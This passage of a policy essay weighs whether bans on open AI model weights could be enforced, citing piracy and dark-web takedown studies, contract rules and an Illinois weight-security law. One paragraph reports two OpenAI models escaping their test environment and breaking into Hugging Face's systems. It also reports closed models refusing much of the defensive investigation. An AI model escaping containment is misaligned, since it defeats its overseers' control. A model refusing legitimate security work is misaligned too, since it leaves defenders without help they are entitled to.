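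The closure of kino.to, a German site for pirated films, had a shorter effect. Police shut it in June 2011. Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert (2018) studied the browsing records of about 5,000 German users and found that piracy fell by roughly 30% for four weeks before other sites took over. The audience was then spread over more sites, so the police would have had to do more work to achieve the same result again.

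Britain's experience suggests that blocking many pirate sites at once changes users' behavior much more than blocking one. Courts there ordered internet providers to block The Pirate Bay in 2012, 19 more sites in 2013 and another 53 in 2014. Danaher, Hersh and colleagues (2020) compared people who had used the blocked sites with people who hadn't. When only The Pirate Bay was blocked, its users mostly went to other pirate sites, and their use of legal services did not rise. The 2014 blocks reduced piracy and increased visits to paid streaming services by 7 to 12%, and the 2013 blocks had similar results. Users can quickly replace a single site, but when dozens disappear together, paying for a legal service may be less trouble than finding another pirate site.

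The film industry's trade association has funded the Carnegie Mellon University research centre behind several of these results, which is a reason for caution. Later reviews provide little evidence on whether penalties reduce piracy. *Copyright Professors and Economists* (Hughes and Smith, 2024) covered 35 peer-reviewed studies, but those examined how much piracy harms legal sales.

### Closing drug markets

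People who sell drugs on the dark web (sites that hide their location and their visitors' addresses) risk long prison sentences, yet they have been harder to deter than music fans. In November 2014, police in several countries closed Silk Road 2.0 and several other markets. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni (2017) tracked listings and sales before and after the operation and found that trade recovered within about two months. Ladegaard (2018) found that sales on such markets increased after news coverage of the life sentence for the original Silk Road's founder, possibly because the coverage told more people where to buy drugs than it frightened away.

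In 2017 Dutch police secretly took over a dark-web market called Hansa and kept it running. The FBI then closed a bigger market, AlphaBay, and many of its users moved to Hansa, where the police were recording their activity. Van Wegberg and Verburgh (2018) studied the sellers who later turned up on a third market, Dream Market. Those from Hansa were more likely to have changed their names and encryption keys, which meant giving up the reputations they had built with customers. The trade continued, but the operation made sellers less sure whom they could trust.

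### How far this carries over to weights

A ban on model weights would probably deter casual users about as well as the copyright measures did, and perhaps better. Someone who wants help with a school essay has little reason to use a banned model when dozens of lawful ones will do. The British results suggest that removing a model from every large hub at once would achieve much more than removing it from Hugging Face alone.

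Weights are harder to suppress than drugs because drug buyers need a new delivery every time, whereas someone who has downloaded a model can use it for years. The copyright studies also measure average behavior, which can differ from the behavior of the few people most likely to do serious harm. Suppose a ban cut the number of people downloading a dangerous model from 100,000 to 10,000, and 20 of the original 100,000 wanted to do serious harm. If 18 of those 20 still got the file because they were willing to search for it, the ban would have reduced downloads by 90% but the number of dangerous users by only 10%.

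How much a partial reduction in use helps depends on the harm. If a ban on models that make fake nudes cuts their use by 90%, far fewer women will be victims. The same reduction would be much less reassuring if one successful user could start an epidemic.

Warnings can still deter people who are only half-tempted. Collier and colleagues (2019) studied websites that let customers pay to knock other people's computers offline. For six months, Britain's National Crime Agency bought search advertisements telling young people that using these sites was illegal. The number of attacks on British targets stopped growing during the campaign, while attacks on American targets kept rising. A notice on a model's old download page would cost very little and might work the same way.

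### An illustrative sum: 500 copies

People often say that once weights are public, a ban is useless because some copy will always survive. A made-up example shows how strong this argument is. Suppose that 500 people each have a copy of a banned model, and that the authorities have a 99% chance of removing any given copy. If the removals are independent, the chance that all 500 disappear is 0.99 multiplied by itself 500 times, or about 0.7%. The chance that at least one survives is therefore:

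1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%

On average, five copies would survive. To get the chance of any survivor down to 5%, the authorities would need about a 99.99% chance of removing each copy, which no police force could manage for files on private drives.

But this calculation depends heavily on the assumption that each copy's removal is independent of the others. If all 500 copies are on the same hub, that hub can remove them all with one decision, and the chance that any survives is much closer to 1%. If some are on offline drives that nobody knows about, their chance of removal is close to zero, and the calculation overestimates the ban's effect.

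It also treats a surviving copy as if everyone could use it, which is often wrong:

- **Hard to find.** If the five survivors are on private drives, most people who want the model won't know whom to ask.
- **Slow.** Moonshot's Kimi K3 takes up 1.56 terabytes. One person uploading it from home at 20 megabits per second would need about a week to send a single copy.
- **Untrusted.** A stranger's file may contain altered weights or malicious software. A downloader who knows the original file's hash can check for this, but many people won't bother or won't know how.
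- **Out of date.** Four months after K3's release, Moonshot's own K3.1 Pro was the leading open-weight model. An old copy may not be worth a week's wait.

These obstacles are real for a student or a small business but minor for a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service, which can wait a week and probably find someone to check the file. As the calculation shows, a ban can't make a popular model disappear, but making it unpopular is a much easier goal.

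### Why firms are easier to move

A company that breaks a weight ban has more to lose than most individuals do. A court can freeze its bank accounts, its customers may find out, and officials can often withdraw a licence or government contract. A company also finds it harder to keep a violation secret, because auditors examine its records and any disgruntled engineer could report it. Someone running K3 alone at home faces none of these risks.

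Individuals and firms differ most before a model is published, because hardly any individual can afford to train a frontier model. After publication, anyone can copy the file. The table gives a rough judgement of what penalties could achieve with four kinds of people and firms.

| Who | Slowing new releases | Recalling published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer in a country with a ban | Strong effect, since it decides whether to publish | Weak, since it can delete only its own copies |
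| Company that uses other developers' models | Little effect, since it isn't the one publishing | Strong effect on its own use, if it knows what it is running |
| Casual individual | Little effect, since they can't train such a model | Moderate effect, mostly because lawful models are easier to get |
| Determined individual | Some effect on would-be leakers inside a company | Weak effect |

### Using the government's contracts

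A government can influence companies without outlawing the models, by refusing to buy from those that use them. In 2025 a bipartisan group in Congress introduced a bill to keep Chinese AI systems out of federal agencies, according to AP's *Bipartisan bill aims to block Chinese AI from federal agencies*. In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees proposed going further by barring Chinese models from work on federal contracts and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure such as power networks, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026).

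Senator Tom Cotton would apply the rule to the whole company, not only to its contract work. Semafor's *Republican urges Trump administration to ban Chinese AI for contractors* describes a letter to the Commerce Secretary in which he argued that open weights may contain hidden backdoors that audits can't rule out. Under such a rule, a software company would have to choose between K3 and the Pentagon, whereas a rule covering only contract work would let it keep using K3 to answer customers' emails as long as it kept the model out of its Pentagon project.

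Contract rules are also fairly easy to enforce. The government could make contractors certify which models they use, and under the False Claims Act, companies that lie to get federal money can already owe three times the government's losses. An employee who reports the fraud can receive up to 30% of what the government recovers, so an engineer who knows that the company's "own model" is really a renamed K3 would have a good financial reason to report it.

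An honest contractor may have more trouble than one that lies, because it may not know where its model came from. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee point out that a model can be adapted, renamed and built into other products without any sign of its origin. Their recommendations include an AI bill of materials, which lists the models inside a product. Such a list would help only if each supplier in the chain was truthful, though a contractor could at least blame a supplier that lied.

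The committees' comparison with Chinese telecoms equipment suggests that official warnings won't be enough. A House committee warned in 2012 that equipment from Huawei and ZTE threatened American networks. Small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert whom Smalley interviewed, expects companies to ignore the security risks of cheap models too. Firms are easier to deter than individuals, but they still need a financial reason to change what they do.

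### Illinois and the duty to guard weights

Firms can also prevent the leaks that put closed models into individuals' hands. Illinois's governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (*Public Act 104-0538*) in July 2026. It requires large developers to explain how they secure unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". Developers must publish and follow such a plan from January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The duty applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

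The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company the law covers, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, so the fine is unlikely to deter anyone by itself. The law's other requirements probably matter more. From 2028 each company must hire an independent auditor every year and publish a summary of the findings. It must also give staff an anonymous way to report problems, and it must not punish covered employees who go to the authorities. But only staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents are covered, so an engineer who happens to notice a badly protected server may not qualify.

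The law has other gaps. It concerns unauthorised transfers of unreleased weights, so a company can still publish its model on purpose. A theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, and the company then has 72 hours to report it. By then, the file could have been on torrent sites for months. Still, a duty to guard weights addresses leaks when the law can do most about them, while one company still has the only copies.

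### Is it enough to reach firms?

Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about AI, argued in June 2026 that a government could stop companies from hosting or using unapproved models even if private downloads continued. Evidence from other kinds of files supports his argument. GitHub removed code that it was allowed to keep, and the gun-file company Defense Distributed turned customers away.

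The usual reply accepts most of this argument. MacCarthy, who wants to ban models that fail safety reviews, quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng's objection that weights spread around the world in minutes and that an American ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers. Peng and Mollick seem to agree about who would obey. They disagree about whether a ban that only legitimate companies obey is worthwhile, which depends on the ban's purpose.

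If a ban aims to keep American businesses from depending on Chinese technology, penalties that change only what firms do would be nearly enough, because firms are the ones that would become dependent. Such penalties would also do a lot to reduce harms that require a large, easy-to-use service. Most people who want a fake nude of a classmate will look for an app, not rent a server and set up a model themselves.

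Restrictions on firms do much less to stop people who attack computers. The House committees describe an attacker who breached several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions within days in the autumn of 2026. According to the public reports they cite, the attacker used an open-source Chinese tool for testing computer security, running on a DeepSeek model. A rule for federal contractors would not have affected this person, and neither would a ban on hosting the model commercially, as long as the attacker had enough hardware to run it.

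The best answer to this objection, at least for a model as large as K3, is that most private users would have to rent machines to run it. A government could require cloud companies to refuse customers who run listed models. That would catch some criminals, but the companies would have to monitor what their customers were doing, and a careful attacker could rent from a provider abroad or use stolen access to someone else's machines.

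Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask in *Where the Weight Lies* whether a ban on open-weight models could be implemented at all, and what it would mean for digital sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it relies on. A government could implement a ban that applies only to companies, as the contract rules show. It could also pass a ban that applies to everyone but could hardly implement it, at least for files that are already public.

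The question about sovereignty is harder, because a country that cuts off access to models gives its allies a reason to find others. Fortune's *Anthropic Fable and Mythos are restored* (2026) reports that more companies, especially in Europe, began talking about open models as a backup after the Commerce Department forced Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June. The most capable open models were Chinese, and American firms had to consider that Washington might cut them off from those as well. A ban on hosting K3 in the United States would probably move some hosting to cloud companies in other countries, and it would affect where foreign firms run the model more than whether they run it.

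### Slowing releases and recalling files

Even if a ban can't recall old models, it may still delay new ones. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which compares policies on open-weight AI in several countries, proposes rigorously assessing each model's risks before deciding how openly to release it. Such a decision binds the developer, a known company with a lot to lose, before anyone else has the weights.

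Even a government review that rarely blocks a release could delay open models. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, expects reviews to move much more slowly for open models than for closed ones, partly because closed models are easier to secure and their sellers are better at lobbying. A delay of a few months can matter because it gives defenders time to prepare. If defenders get a closed model in March that can find security flaws, and attackers get an open one in September, the defenders have had six months to repair their systems.

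The delay lasts only as long as every leading developer is subject to the rule. An American ban that kept Amazon's Ergo off the internet would not have delayed the best openly available capabilities, because Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was stronger. Similarly, according to an article in Just Security, export controls may cause some delay but are unlikely to succeed once open releases have spread the technology worldwide. An agreement that included China could cause a much longer delay, since so few companies anywhere can train these models.

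### The costs of pursuing individuals

A government could still prosecute a few individuals as examples, but it would have to choose them from many people who had done the same thing, and the easiest to find would often be the least dangerous. The Supreme Court allowed similar prosecutions in *Wayte v. United States* (1985). Several hundred thousand young men had failed to register for a possible military draft, and the government prosecuted only a handful, all of whom had either written to officials to announce their refusal or been reported by others. Under a weight ban, researchers who post a model under their own names would be in the same position as the men who wrote letters.

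The record companies' campaign shows how pursuing people in bulk can go wrong. One of the first people they sued was a 12-year-old girl in New York, whose mother settled for $2,000. They also sued a 66-year-old sculptor over rap songs and dropped the case after it emerged that the file-sharing program didn't run on her Macintosh. France's scheme was milder but expensive. According to French press reports in 2020, Hadopi had cost the public about €82 million over ten years, while courts had imposed about €87,000 in fines.

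Penalties can also frighten people doing useful work. In 2001 Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, withdrew a paper on weaknesses in music copy protection after the industry warned he might be sued. He presented it four months later, after going to court himself. NTIA's *Policy Approaches* warned in 2024 that restricting weights could slow research on AI safety and security, including interpretability, the study of how models work inside. Researchers need the weights for this work because they have to examine and change them.

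Defenders against cyberattacks may need the weights too. In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Brookings recounts that Hugging Face first tried to investigate with closed models, which refused much of the work because studying an attack resembled carrying one out. It finished the investigation with Nvidia's compressed version of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu. Under a strict ban on Chinese models and their derivatives, Hugging Face could have broken the law by using it.

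Finally, penalties can't deter private copying unless people think they might be caught. The authorities can easily watch public torrents, but they would need informants or access to people's devices to detect a hard drive passed between friends or an encrypted transfer between two homes. A state could scan everyone's computers for banned files, but it would have to examine private files in detail to find fine-tuned copies. That would be a serious invasion of privacy to catch people who, in most cases, wanted a free chatbot.
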